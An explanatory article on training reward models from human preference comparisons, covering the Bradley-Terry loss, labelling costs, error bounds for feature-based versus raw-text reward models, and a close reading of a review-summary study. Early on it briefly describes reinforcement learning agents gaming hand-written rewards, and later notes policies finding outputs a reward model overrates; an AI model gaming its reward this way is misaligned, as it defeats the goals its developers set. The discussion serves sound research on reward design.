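# Domain knowledge in reward models: training on fewer human preference labels

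## What a reward model learns from human comparisons

A reward model scores an AI system's outputs, and its scores should predict how much people would prefer each one. Developers use reward models when nobody can write down a formula for quality, as with a good summary or a tactful answer. They train the model on comparisons, also called preference labels. Each comparison is one person's judgement that one output is better than another for the same prompt. Training usually takes thousands of comparisons or more. Developers can need fewer comparisons if they also use domain knowledge, which is what people know about good outputs in a task before they have compared any.

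Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and in the classical version an engineer writes the reward function by hand. Hand-written rewards go wrong easily. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early to escape negative rewards, and others that collect intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal. In RLHF, a model learns the reward function from people's judgements instead. The survey traces the approach to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011.

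### From comparisons to a trained policy

Take an online shop that wants a short summary of the customer reviews under each product. The system in training, which the literature calls the policy, is a language model that can already follow instructions. RLHF then goes in three steps:

1. The policy writes two summaries of the same reviews and a person picks the better one. This repeats across many products.
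2. Developers fit a reward model to those choices.
3. The policy writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its scores rise.

(Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cuts the steps a little differently: he counts the instruction training as the first and folds collection and fitting into the second.)

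Developers can train the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues give several reasons for keeping the reward model: fitting it is ordinary supervised learning, developers can test it alone before any policy depends on it, and the policy can keep learning from outputs that no person has labelled. When developers use a reward model, the comparisons affect the policy only through that model, so any reduction in the number of labels needed has to come from how they build and fit it.

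### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Most reward models for language rest on the Bradley-Terry model of preference. It gives every item a hidden positive strength p, and the chance that a judge picks A over B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). As Lambert shows, writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, turns this into

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

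The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves each probability unchanged, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself.

Fitting the model means choosing its parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as likely as possible. For one comparison the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

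Suppose the product is a pair of headphones. Summary A covers sound, comfort and battery life, while summary B is shorter and omits the battery. The reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that 82% of judges would pick A. If the annotator picks A, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the annotator picks B, which the model gave a probability of 0.18, the loss is about 1.70. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability the model gave to the summary the annotator didn't pick. This is 0.18 if the annotator picks A and 0.82 if the annotator picks B, so the surprising label produces a gradient about four and a half times as large as the expected one.

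In the standard design, the reward model is a language model with a small added linear layer, which turns the model's internal representation of the last word-piece into a single number. Developers usually train it for one pass over the data, because further passes make it memorise its examples.

### Why reading raw text takes so many labels

The eight open reward models that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained in *Skywork-Reward-V2* have between 0.6 billion and 8 billion adjustable parameters, but each comparison supplies at most one bit of information, A or B. Some annotation projects ask for more, such as a position on an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but Lambert notes that developers still reduce the answer to a binary signal when they train the reward model.

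The label also doesn't record the annotator's reason. When an annotator prefers the headphone summary that mentions the battery, the label fits "covers more aspects", "is longer" and "opens with the word *These*" equally well. Training can favour the right explanation only after many more pairs in which these properties don't all occur together. The wrong explanations are also a practical problem. Lambert lists verbosity and the opening words of an answer among the known biases in preference data, and these biases can pass into the finished model.

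Human annotators often disagree about which response is better. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues had two people label the same 50 comparisons on each of two tasks. The two agreed 80% of the time on general helpfulness but only 60% on summaries of Reddit posts, where coin flips would give 50%. Fifty comparisons is a small sample and the rates could easily be off by several points, but *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) also reports fairly low human agreement on such summaries, at 69%. Liu and colleagues asked annotators to relabel an already verified set without help from language models, and the new labels matched the earlier ones 81% of the time on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones.

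A rough calculation shows how much less information a label carries when annotators disagree more often. Suppose each pair has a true winner and two annotators miss it independently and equally often. If they agree on 80% of pairs, each is right about 89% of the time, and a label carries about half a bit of information about the true winner. If they agree on 60%, each is right about 72% of the time and a label carries about 0.15 bits, so a developer needs roughly three such labels to learn as much as from one label at 80% agreement. The assumption of a true winner is optimistic, because annotators can disagree without either being mistaken. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this. With a score gap of 1.5, it predicts that 18% of labels will go against the better summary.

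Domain experts may agree with each other more. *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Nath, Siledar and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.63 among domain experts who compared summaries of product reviews. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The two annotators of the Reddit summaries reached 0.21. The tasks also differed, so expertise may not explain the whole gap.

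Training on too few labels can make a model much worse. Banerjee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Before training, its summaries beat the reference summary 41% of the time according to a language model judge. After 230 comparisons they won only 20% of the time, and the model needed about 6,000 to recover its original win rate. They fitted the policy directly to the preferred summaries and then to the comparisons, without a separate reward model, so the numbers do not apply directly to reward models, but the policy still had to learn from raw text what people liked.

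### How large the datasets are and what a label costs

Nath and colleagues report that the public preference sets of 2021 and 2022 ranged from 20,000 to more than 200,000 comparisons. Today's largest sets are much larger, but people label only a small part of them. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and trained their main models on 26 million. People verified fewer than 500,000 of the pairs, and language models and earlier reward models checked the rest. Fewer than twenty annotators made 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total, so people may have verified far fewer than 500,000 pairs.

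In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs did not lift the reward model above its starting point, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. More careful labeling also helped. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points. When annotators also had written guidance for each pair, and a search engine and language models to check facts, their labels raised it by 3.2 points.

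Commercial developers mostly keep their human comparisons private. According to Lambert, the largest recent human preference datasets that a model developer has released are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets.

Labeling prices are hard to compare across papers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated the price of human labels from Google Cloud's annotation rates, while *HRLAIF* (2024) reports the cost of having three annotators judge every pair. The table lists these older figures beside newer ones.

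| Source | One human comparison | One label from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| *HRLAIF* | ¥6.3, three annotators | ¥0.32 per prompt with nine responses |
| Liu and colleagues | $0.10 to $0.70 | no single price |
| Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 to $1.55 | $0.01 to $0.02, including the text |
| Lambert | $1 or more, sometimes over $10 per prompt | under $0.01 |

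These figures only approximate market prices. Some of the annotators behind the $0.10 to $0.70 range were unpaid authors. The $1.30 figure is a 2022 project's crowdwork bill divided by its number of samples, and covers only labour.

At $1.30 a label, 20,000 comparisons cost $26,000 and 200,000 cost $260,000. Buying through a vendor costs more than those sums suggest. Lambert describes a small contract as one of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and expects the buyer to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) repeats an estimate of about $8 million for the preference data behind Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model.

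There is no good published price for expert labels. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared experts, students, crowdworkers and language models at marking opinions in text. It calls expert annotation costly and hard to scale, but gives prices only for crowdworkers and language models. Lambert's figure of over $10 per prompt is probably the better guide. At $10 a label, the same 20,000 comparisons would cost $200,000, which very few shops would spend on review summaries.

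Labeling is also a recurring expense. Lambert writes that comparisons work best when the outputs come from the current family of models, so old labels lose value as the policy changes. Developers can't simply reuse labels from another task either. Nath and colleagues point out that people want invention in creative writing but not in answers to factual questions.

### Three places where domain knowledge can enter

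Knowledge about review summaries can change the reward model's input, how it computes the reward, or what else it trains on. Nath and colleagues built a version of each approach for the same task.

Features change what the model reads. A feature is a number that describes one property of an output, such as how many product aspects a summary covers. Nath and colleagues settled on seven: coverage of aspects, coverage of opinions, faithfulness to those opinions, conciseness, relevance, hallucination (claims that no reviewer made) and correct language. A grader, which is a language model that scores features or decides whether an output meets a criterion, reads the reviews and the summary and returns the seven numbers. The reward model never sees the text. If it is a plain weighted sum,

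r = w1·v1 + w2·v2 + … + w7·v7,

the comparisons have only seven weights to settle, and a constant term would cancel in the subtraction anyway. Nath and colleagues used a small neural network in place of the sum, which has more weights but is still nowhere near a language model. The catch is that a property missing from the list stays invisible however many comparisons the shop collects.

Rules fix some or all of the reward computation in advance. A rule is a written statement of which properties make an output better or worse, for example that a summary with an invented claim always ranks below one without. One baseline in the review-summary work uses a simple rule that sets the reward to the average of the seven feature values. This requires no comparisons, but it gives a grammar slip the same weight as a false claim about the battery, and a shop may not consider them equally important.

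Auxiliary signals add training information other than human comparisons, without changing the reader or the formula. Nath and colleagues prompted a language model for good, slightly bad and very bad summaries of the same reviews, then trained a reward model as if people had ranked them in that order. Lambert describes a similar method that uses constraints. A model writes one summary when asked for under 50 words and another when given no limit. Both are then paired with the prompt that includes the limit, with the first labeled as preferred and the second as rejected. These pairs cost almost nothing because they need no annotator, but the reward model learns from them only the constraint used to build them, in this case to respect a word limit.

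### Four kinds of human work

A project can report very few comparisons and still have used a good deal of human effort. At least four kinds of work go into a reward model, and papers count them differently:

1. Comparisons that train the reward model. Nath and colleagues collected 940, all from domain experts.
2. Labels that tune or check a grader. A shop might pay people to mark which aspects each review mentions and then adjust the grader until its answers match. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* gives a price for labels close to this kind: £0.41 per example, with three crowdworkers on each.
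3. Expert time spent on writing features or rules. Nath and colleagues held "multiple discussions" with experts from an e-commerce platform before they had their seven features, and those hours do not appear in the 940.
4. Test labels, the comparisons that developers hold back from training to see how often the reward model picks the same winner as people do.

Every method needs test labels, so they don't affect the difference in human effort between methods. Grader labels and expert hours do, because a reward model that reads raw text needs neither. Liu and colleagues' annotators took between ten seconds and five minutes per comparison, so ten hours of expert discussion take as long as 120 to 3,600 comparisons, before accounting for the experts' higher pay. Those hours are well spent if the features save a shop 20,000 labels, but may not be if they save only 500.

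Sometimes a single label is used for several of these purposes. Liu and colleagues used their human-verified pairs to choose between versions of the reward model, to train a second reward model that filtered the rest of the data, and to provide worked examples in the prompts of the language models that labelled further pairs. Labels that have helped shape the reward model are no longer a clean test of it, so Liu and colleagues take their headline scores from separate public benchmarks.

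## Deciding whether domain knowledge will save labels

With features, a reward model has fewer unknowns to estimate from comparisons, but it can't account for anything the features leave out. Statistical theory gives a rough estimate of both effects, so before paying for any expert time, a developer can judge whether features are likely to beat a reward model that uses raw text.

### How quickly error falls

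Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the seven for review summaries. Call the number of features d and the number of comparisons n. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that fitting the Bradley-Terry model then gives an error of at most about

error = C · d / n,

where C is a constant that grows with the range of the rewards.

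This error is the squared difference between the model's score gap and the true score gap, averaged over the pairs in the training data. An error of 0.04 therefore means that score gaps are typically off by 0.2. If people liked two summaries equally, a model with that error might predict that 55% of judges would pick the first one, instead of 50%.

The error grows with the number of unknown weights, d, because annotators are noisy and the model estimates every weight slightly wrong. With n labels, each weight adds about 1/n to the error, so d weights add about d/n. A feature that nobody cares about adds as much as an important one, since the model still has to learn from labels that its weight is zero. Going from 400 unknown weights to seven cuts the labels needed for a given error by a factor of about 57.

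With perfect labels, very few comparisons could be enough. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a proof that, in the best case, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen examples are enough to learn a reward that is linear in p features. For the shop, which has seven features, that would be eight summaries. But the proof assumes that each comparison gives the exact difference in reward between two examples, so seven comparisons give seven equations for seven unknowns. Real annotators usually say only which example is better, and they disagree with each other. According to the paper, far more than p + 1 comparisons will probably be needed in practice, because people generally don't know whether the reward is linear or which examples to compare.

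### When only a few features matter

A developer who can't list the right features can still bet that few of them matter. The layer just before a language model's output holds a long row of numbers, 2,048 of them in Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B. Each can serve as a feature, and most are probably irrelevant to any one preference. Call the number of features with a non-zero weight k. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, prove that the best achievable error is then about

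error = C · k log(d/k) / n.

Their theorem assumes that the reward is exactly linear in a fixed, known set of features, that no more than half of the features matter, and that the features vary independently enough across the pairs. It measures error on the training pairs.

The logarithm in k log(d/k) comes from not knowing which k features to use. There are about 3 × 10^19 ways to choose seven features out of 2,048. Since a comparison supplies at most one bit, finding the right seven takes at least 65 comparisons, even if annotators make no mistakes. With natural logarithms, k log(d/k) is about 40. Assuming that only seven features matter therefore reduces the numerator from 2,048 to about 40, and an expert who can identify those seven reduces it further to 7.

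The method that reaches this rate tries every subset of features, which would take far too long. Yao and colleagues also analyse a practical substitute, which pushes small weights to zero by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. It nearly matches the ideal rate if the features do not overlap too much. Without that condition, the guarantee weakens to the square root of k log(d)/n, and halving the error takes four times as many labels instead of twice. The numbers inside a language model may well overlap more than the condition allows.

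Yao and colleagues tried the penalty on two public datasets: rm-static, which has 76,300 comparisons of machine-written replies, and SHP, which has human-written posts from Reddit. First they froze Llama-3.2-1B and trained only the final layer of weights. The penalty raised test accuracy by at least 3%. Then they trained whole models, and the gain shrank to about one percentage point:

| Model trained in full | rm-static, no penalty | rm-static, penalty | SHP, no penalty | SHP, penalty |
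|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.5% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4% | 69.4% | 66.5% | 67.3% |

Some of that point may be luck, because each penalty figure is the best result from thirteen penalty strengths, averaged over three to five runs. Moving from the smallest base model to the largest added 7.9 points on rm-static and 5.7 on SHP, so the choice of base model mattered much more than the penalty.

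In the frozen model, between 4.2% and 7.5% of the weights ended up non-zero. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) cites these figures in support of the view that human preferences usually depend on a few factors. They are weak support. On rm-static the share rose from 4.5% with 800 comparisons to 7.5% with 3,200, and Yao and colleagues weakened the penalty as the data grew, so the share partly reflects the settings. There is better evidence in *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, where just five to ten concepts, such as a reply with headers and several paragraphs, accounted for much of the signal that text embeddings could predict in six datasets. (A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning.)

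A simple reward helps less if the developer trains the policy directly on comparisons. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* argues that a policy's target is always more complex than a reward model's, so direct training can need many more comparisons even when the two models are the same size.

### The approximation floor

Both rates assume that the features contain everything people care about. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* and split a reward model's error into two parts. The stochastic error comes from having a finite sample of comparisons, and it shrinks as n grows. The approximation error is the gap between the true reward and the best reward the chosen type of model can represent, and it does not depend on n.

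For a model that takes only features as input, the second part is the approximation floor, the error that would remain even with unlimited comparisons. If shoppers care about the tone of a summary and none of the seven features covers tone, a friendly summary and a rude one can get identical scores.

Published measurements of the floor vary a lot. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), a language model turned each comparison into 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. A simple weighted model of those features predicted 71.3% of held-out human preferences. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data scored about 72%, so using only the 23 features lowered accuracy by less than a point.

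Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found a larger gap. They used an algorithm to extract 32 features per dataset from text embeddings, with about four active in any one pair. Across seven datasets, the features reached an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.766, so the features kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Some of this loss came from the embeddings, which also scored below the reward model when used alone.

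Neither result settles what a team should expect. The 52-billion-parameter model dates from 2022, and a newer baseline might have beaten the 23 features by more. Movva and colleagues' features came from an algorithm and covered open-ended conversation. Experts writing criteria for one narrow task may well miss less, but neither paper includes a test of that.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and assume the constant C is one. The feature model has seven features and an error floor of 0.04, so its error is 0.04 + 7/n. The raw-text model has no floor and behaves as if it had 400 unknowns, so its error is 400/n. The 400 is roughly k log(d/k) for the frozen Llama model with 7.5% of its 2,048 weights non-zero.

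| Comparisons | Feature model | Raw-text model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.110 | 4.000 |
| 940 | 0.047 | 0.426 |
| 5,000 | 0.041 | 0.080 |
| 9,825 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| 20,000 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 0.040 | 0.004 |

At 940 comparisons, the number that Nath and colleagues collected for review summaries, the raw-text model's error is about nine times the feature-based model's. The curves cross near 9,800 comparisons, after which the raw-text model has the lower error and keeps improving. The crossing point is the difference in the number of unknowns divided by the feature-based model's error floor, here 393/0.04. Halving that floor by adding a missing feature would move the crossing to almost 20,000 comparisons.

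The label saving is the number of comparisons the baseline needs divided by the number the method needs to reach the same quality. In this example, it depends heavily on the quality the shop wants. To reach an error of 0.11, the feature model needs 100 comparisons and the raw-text model needs about 3,600, a 36-fold saving. For an error of 0.05, they need 700 and 8,000, an 11-fold saving. For 0.041, they need 7,000 and about 9,800, a 1.4-fold saving. The feature model cannot reach an error below 0.04 with any number of comparisons. A claim that a method "saves 90% of labels" therefore means little without the accuracy at which the saving was measured.

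### Where the example could go wrong

The figure of 400 unknowns is the shakiest input, because pretraining lowers it. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) measures the smallest number of free parameters that can nearly solve a fine-tuning task. Pretraining reduced that number, and larger models tended to have smaller ones. This is not the same quantity as d in the error formula, but it points in the same direction: a stronger base model has less left to learn from comparisons. With 100 unknowns in place of 400, the curves cross at about 2,300 comparisons. With 40 they cross at about 800, so a shop with 940 comparisons would do slightly better with raw text. A label saving measured against an old base model may not survive a change to a new one. (A better base model can also make a better grader, which would lower the floor and win back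 some of the saving.)

Real rewards need not be weighted sums either. An invented claim about the battery may ruin a summary no matter how many aspects the summary covers, but a weighted sum can only subtract a fixed amount for that claim. A developer can let the reward take any smooth shape, but in theory this requires many more comparisons. In the guarantee that Luo and colleagues prove, the squared error falls as n^(−β/(d+2β)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of inputs and β measures how smooth the reward is. With seven inputs and β = 1, halving the error could take 512 times as many comparisons, compared with twice as many for a weighted sum. That is a worst case, and a small neural network like the one Nath and colleagues used probably does much better. Still, a flexible model of seven features has more than seven unknowns to learn, while a strict weighted sum may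 leave more error that extra labels can't remove.

Grader mistakes also add error. Suppose a mention of the battery is worth 0.5 points of reward, both summaries in a pair mention it, and the grader independently misses each mention 10% of the time. The grader then misses exactly one of the two mentions in 18% of pairs, which shifts the reward gap between the summaries by 0.5 and adds 0.045 to the average squared error. Mistakes on this one feature would more than double the floor in the example.

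More comparisons don't remove that kind of error. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) analyse a Bradley-Terry reward whose features are estimates. The features come from an imperfect model of a hidden state, such as a user's intent, rather than from a grader, but the structure is the same. In their bound, one term vanishes as comparisons accumulate, another depends only on how accurate the features are, and a third comes from a correction that keeps the fit stable. A team with a noisy grader should therefore use its next hundred labels to check the grader before collecting more comparisons.

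In practice, the constant is larger than 1. A standard large-sample calculation for the Bradley-Terry model gives at least 4, and applying 4 to both curves moves the crossing from 9,800 comparisons to about 39,000. The proven guarantees are much looser. With rewards in a narrow range, the constant in Yao and colleagues' main upper bound is roughly 1,300. The constant also rises steeply with the range. In Zhu and colleagues' bound, allowing scores up to 5 instead of 1 multiplies it by almost 900. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also describes the number of comparisons needed as growing exponentially with the largest reward. The theory is useful for comparing two designs, but not for calculating how many labels to order.

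Developers usually report preference accuracy, the share of held-out human comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred output higher, rather than squared error. If the model scores the gap between two outputs as 0.9 when it should be 1.5, the squared error is large but the model still ranks them correctly. Luo and colleagues bound the loss in true quality when a policy always picks the output with the highest score. If many of the best outputs are only slightly better than their rivals, the bound is the cube root of the squared error, which is 0.34 for a squared error of 0.04. If the best output is nearly always clearly better, the bound approaches 0.04 itself. (Both figures again set constants to one.) A floor can therefore do more harm in tasks where the best outputs are often close in quality to their rivals.

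### Questions to ask before starting

Whether domain knowledge will save labels depends partly on whether experts can name the criteria. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that people may find it hard to identify and articulate the features that matter to them. One workaround they describe is to ask only whether two behaviours are similar or different in the ways that matter, and to learn the features from the answers. Still, people can often give at least part of the reason. Movva and colleagues checked 5,000 written explanations of preferences against the features their algorithm found active in the same pairs. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one of these features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. A team can run a small version of this test by asking experts to explain a few dozen choices and counting how many reasons are missing from the draft list. If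 many are, the floor is probably high.

The grader must also be able to score those criteria. It can easily count the aspects a summary covers, but some properties are hard to detect from the text. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers from their datasets, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. A grader of review summaries can at least check claims against the reviews. In a field such as medicine or law, a grader may need the same expertise that makes the labels expensive.

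The number of labels a project can afford determines which side of the crossing it is on. In the worked example, 9,800 comparisons cost about $13,000 at $1.30 each and $98,000 at $10 each. A developer who can use ordinary annotators might buy the labels and skip the features. One who needs expert annotators probably can't, which makes the features much more attractive. The choice is not final, because comparisons collected for a feature model can later train a raw-text model. A developer can also fit both models to growing portions of a pilot set and plot their accuracy, which gives a better estimate of the crossing than any formula.

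The decision also depends on how often the criteria will change. If shoppers start to care more about conciseness, the shop can keep its features and collect a few hundred new comparisons to refit seven weights, while a raw-text model may need thousands. Adding a new criterion, such as a legal duty to mention safety complaints, takes more work because someone has to define the feature and check the grader on it. Preferences also differ between audiences. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, while annotators in two other datasets marked them down. A shop that opens a second site for a different audience will probably need to refit the weights and may need to consult its experts again.

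## Building a reward from expert-chosen features

Once a team has decided that features are worth trying, the work goes in four steps:

1. Experts name the properties that make an output good.
2. A grader scores every output on each property.
3. The team checks whether people really prefer the outputs with higher scores.
4. The team fits a small reward model to the comparisons, using only those scores.

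Only steps 3 and 4 need comparisons, and one batch can serve both if the team holds some back for testing.

### Hand-designed features in robotics

Robotics researchers learned rewards this way before language models could act as graders. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues learned a reward for autonomous driving by asking people questions. Their program picked each question to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible, and it reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions.

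*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) sped up the questioning. Its driving reward is a weighted sum of four features: keeping to the lane, speed, a straight heading and avoiding collisions. A person watches two simulated drives and picks the better one. The probability of each answer follows the same sigmoid formula as the Bradley-Terry model, so only the four weights are unknown.

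The program keeps 1,000 candidate sets of weights that fit the answers so far. If nearly all of them give a careful drive a higher reward than one that ends in a crash, asking about that pair would provide almost no information. A pair that splits the candidates evenly is more useful, because either answer counts against about half of them. In the driving task, finding the single best question took 79 seconds. To shorten the wait, Bıyık and Sadigh chose ten questions at a time from a large pool of ready-made pairs and dropped near-duplicates, which cut the time to about five seconds per question.

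Ten people then answered 150 questions each. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving in a test with fixed speed, and about 100 for a second task, tossing a ball at a basket. Both figures are Bıyık and Sadigh's judgement of when the learning had converged. They did not test how many answers a model without the four features would have needed.

Robotics also has advantages that a shop with review summaries lacks. A simulator measures the distance to the lane exactly, so the features contain no grader error. The program can generate almost any pair of drives for a person to compare, and it learns one person's taste at a time. Even so, the learned weights were less certain for two of the ten drivers. One preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses and accepted them to keep up speed.

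### Scoring review summaries

Nath and colleagues used Mistral-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, as their grader. For each of the seven features, they wrote a long prompt with a rough rubric and asked for a score from 0 to 5. A summary loses points for opinion faithfulness if, for example, it says reviewers were unhappy with a phone's battery when they were happy with it. Higher is better on all seven scales, so a 5 for hallucination means that the summary contains no invented claims.

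The same model also wrote the good, slightly bad and very bad summaries, about 185,000 of them for 20,763 products. Three annotators then made the 940 comparisons on a sample of the products. Nath and colleagues call them domain experts, but they were language-processing researchers who had published on review summaries. Neither they nor the e-commerce experts who helped choose the features can represent ordinary shoppers, whose preferences might produce different weights for the seven features.

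To check the grader, Nath and colleagues averaged its scores over the summaries that annotators preferred and over those they rejected:

| Feature (higher is better) | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect coverage | 3.69 | 2.84 | 0.85 |
| Opinion faithfulness | 4.02 | 3.05 | 0.97 |
| Opinion coverage | 3.92 | 3.22 | 0.70 |
| Conciseness | 4.05 | 3.44 | 0.61 |
| Relevance | 4.10 | 3.10 | 1.00 |
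| Hallucination (5 = none) | 3.99 | 2.79 | 1.20 |
| Language correctness | 4.50 | 3.32 | 1.18 |
| Sum | 28.27 | 21.76 | 6.51 |

Every gap has the expected sign, but this is a weak test. A grader that judged only a summary's overall quality and repeated that judgment in all seven scores would also pass. The gap of 1.18 for language correctness may be a sign of this, because one language model wrote all of these summaries, and the very bad example that Nath and colleagues print, a rant about a laptop cover, is perfectly grammatical. A shop could test its grader more directly by having people mark a hundred summaries for one property at a time and counting how often the grader agrees.

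The preferred summaries were also longer, averaging 85 words against 67 for the rejected ones. Nath and colleagues explain that longer summaries contain more specifics, which is plausible, but they don't report how well word count alone would predict the annotators' choices. If it did nearly as well as the seven features, the features would add little.

### What the comparisons can change

The averages in the table can represent one typical pair of summaries. If the reward is a weighted sum and every feature has an illustrative weight of 0.2, the preferred summary gets 28.27 × 0.2 = 5.65 and the rejected one gets 4.35. The difference is 1.30, and sigmoid(1.30) is about 0.79, so the model predicts that 79% of judges would choose the preferred summary.

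In this pair, the first summary is better on all seven features. It would score higher under any positive weights, so a team could have ranked the two correctly without collecting any comparisons. The team would need comparisons only to determine how confident to be in that ranking.

Weights affect which summary scores higher only when features conflict. Suppose one headphone summary beats another by a point on aspect coverage and a point on opinion coverage, but scores 1.5 points lower on hallucination because it invents a claim about the battery. With equal weights of 0.2, the reward gap is 0.2 × (1 + 1 − 1.5) = 0.1, slightly in favour of the summary with the invented claim. If comparisons raise the weight on hallucination to 0.5 and the other weights stay at 0.2, the gap becomes 0.4 − 0.75 = −0.35, and the other summary scores higher. A shop with a small labelling budget should therefore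 send annotators pairs in which the features disagree. Bıyık and Sadigh's program similarly looked for questions that split the candidate weights.

The small neural network that Nath and colleagues used can also learn that one feature matters more when another is low. To see what it had learned, they raised and lowered each feature by 0.1 while holding the others fixed, and measured how much the reward changed. Hallucination affected the reward most, and opinion faithfulness and aspect coverage also affected it a lot. This fits the annotators' report that invented claims were their main reason for rejecting a summary.

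The loss printed in the paper, −log sigmoid(r(rejected) − r(preferred)), has its two terms reversed, so minimizing it would give rejected summaries the higher scores. Anyone rebuilding the method would need to swap the terms first. The reversal is almost certainly a misprint, because a policy trained on an inverted reward should have scored worse on the features, and the trained policy scored higher than its supervised counterpart on all seven for the Amazon test products.

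### How the policy used the reward

The policy was BART-Large, an older and much smaller language model than Mistral-7B. Nath and colleagues chose it partly to match earlier summarisation systems. They also found that larger models, including Mistral-7B, already summarised reviews well, so they could not have reliably credited any improvement to the reward. A shop today would probably start from a larger model and may gain less from the reward.

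Running the grader on every new summary during training would have taken too much computing, so the policy learned from summaries that Mistral-7B had already written and the researchers had scored in advance. Seven features for about 185,000 summaries required roughly 1.3 million scores. A reward model that reads raw text needs only one pass per summary, so the feature method saves annotators' time but uses much more computing.

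This shortcut also tested the reward less severely than ordinary RLHF, in which the policy writes new outputs and can produce ones that the reward model overrates. Here the policy only received rewards for Mistral's summaries, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well the seven features would work with a policy that can find their weaknesses.

### How much the 940 comparisons added

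Nath and colleagues trained several versions of BART-Large, and comparing them shows how much of the improvement depended on human labels. Their main automatic measure is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. Higher scores are better. They rely mostly on six test sets with revised references, including AMAZON-R, and the last column below is a plain average over all six.

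| How the policy learned | Human comparisons | AMAZON-R | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating Mistral's summaries (supervised) | 0 | 18.07 | 19.5 |
| Reward: plain average of the seven features | 0 | 18.81 | 20.2 |
| Reward: model trained on machine-made rankings | 0 | 18.61 | 20.2 |
| Reward: network fitted to the comparisons | 940 | 19.23 | 20.6 |
| Directly on the comparisons, with no reward model | 940 | 15.03 | 17.0 |

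On AMAZON-R, the plain average of the features raised the score by 0.74 points, and the human comparisons added another 0.42. The split is similar across the six test sets, with about 60% of the improvement coming from the plain average, which uses no human comparisons. The gain from the comparisons is small but fairly consistent, since the fitted network beat the plain average on all six sets. The model trained on machine-made rankings scored slightly higher than the fitted network on one set.

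The headline improvement of about four ROUGE-L points over earlier systems has a different source. On AMAZON-R, the best earlier system scored 14.69. Supervised training on Mistral's summaries closed 3.4 of the 4.5 points between that system and the final policy, so most of the advance came from a better training set. (On the original Amazon and Oposum+ references, the earlier systems still score higher. Nath and colleagues put this down to the references, which read like individual reviews or consist of sentences copied from them.)

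Word overlap with a reference is a crude measure of quality, so judgements of the summaries matter more. Three experts ranked summaries for the 32 products in the Amazon test set. They preferred the final policy to the supervised one 56% of the time and the reverse 28% of the time. The final policy won 46% of its comparisons with the policy trained on the plain average and lost 31%, or about 15 products to 10. If those two policies were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about two times in five.

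GPT-4 made more judgements but did not give a uniform answer:

| Test set | Products | Final policy wins | Plain-average policy wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 32 | 46% | 44% |
| Oposum+ | 60 | 46% | 44% |
| Flipkart | 147 | 54% | 30% |

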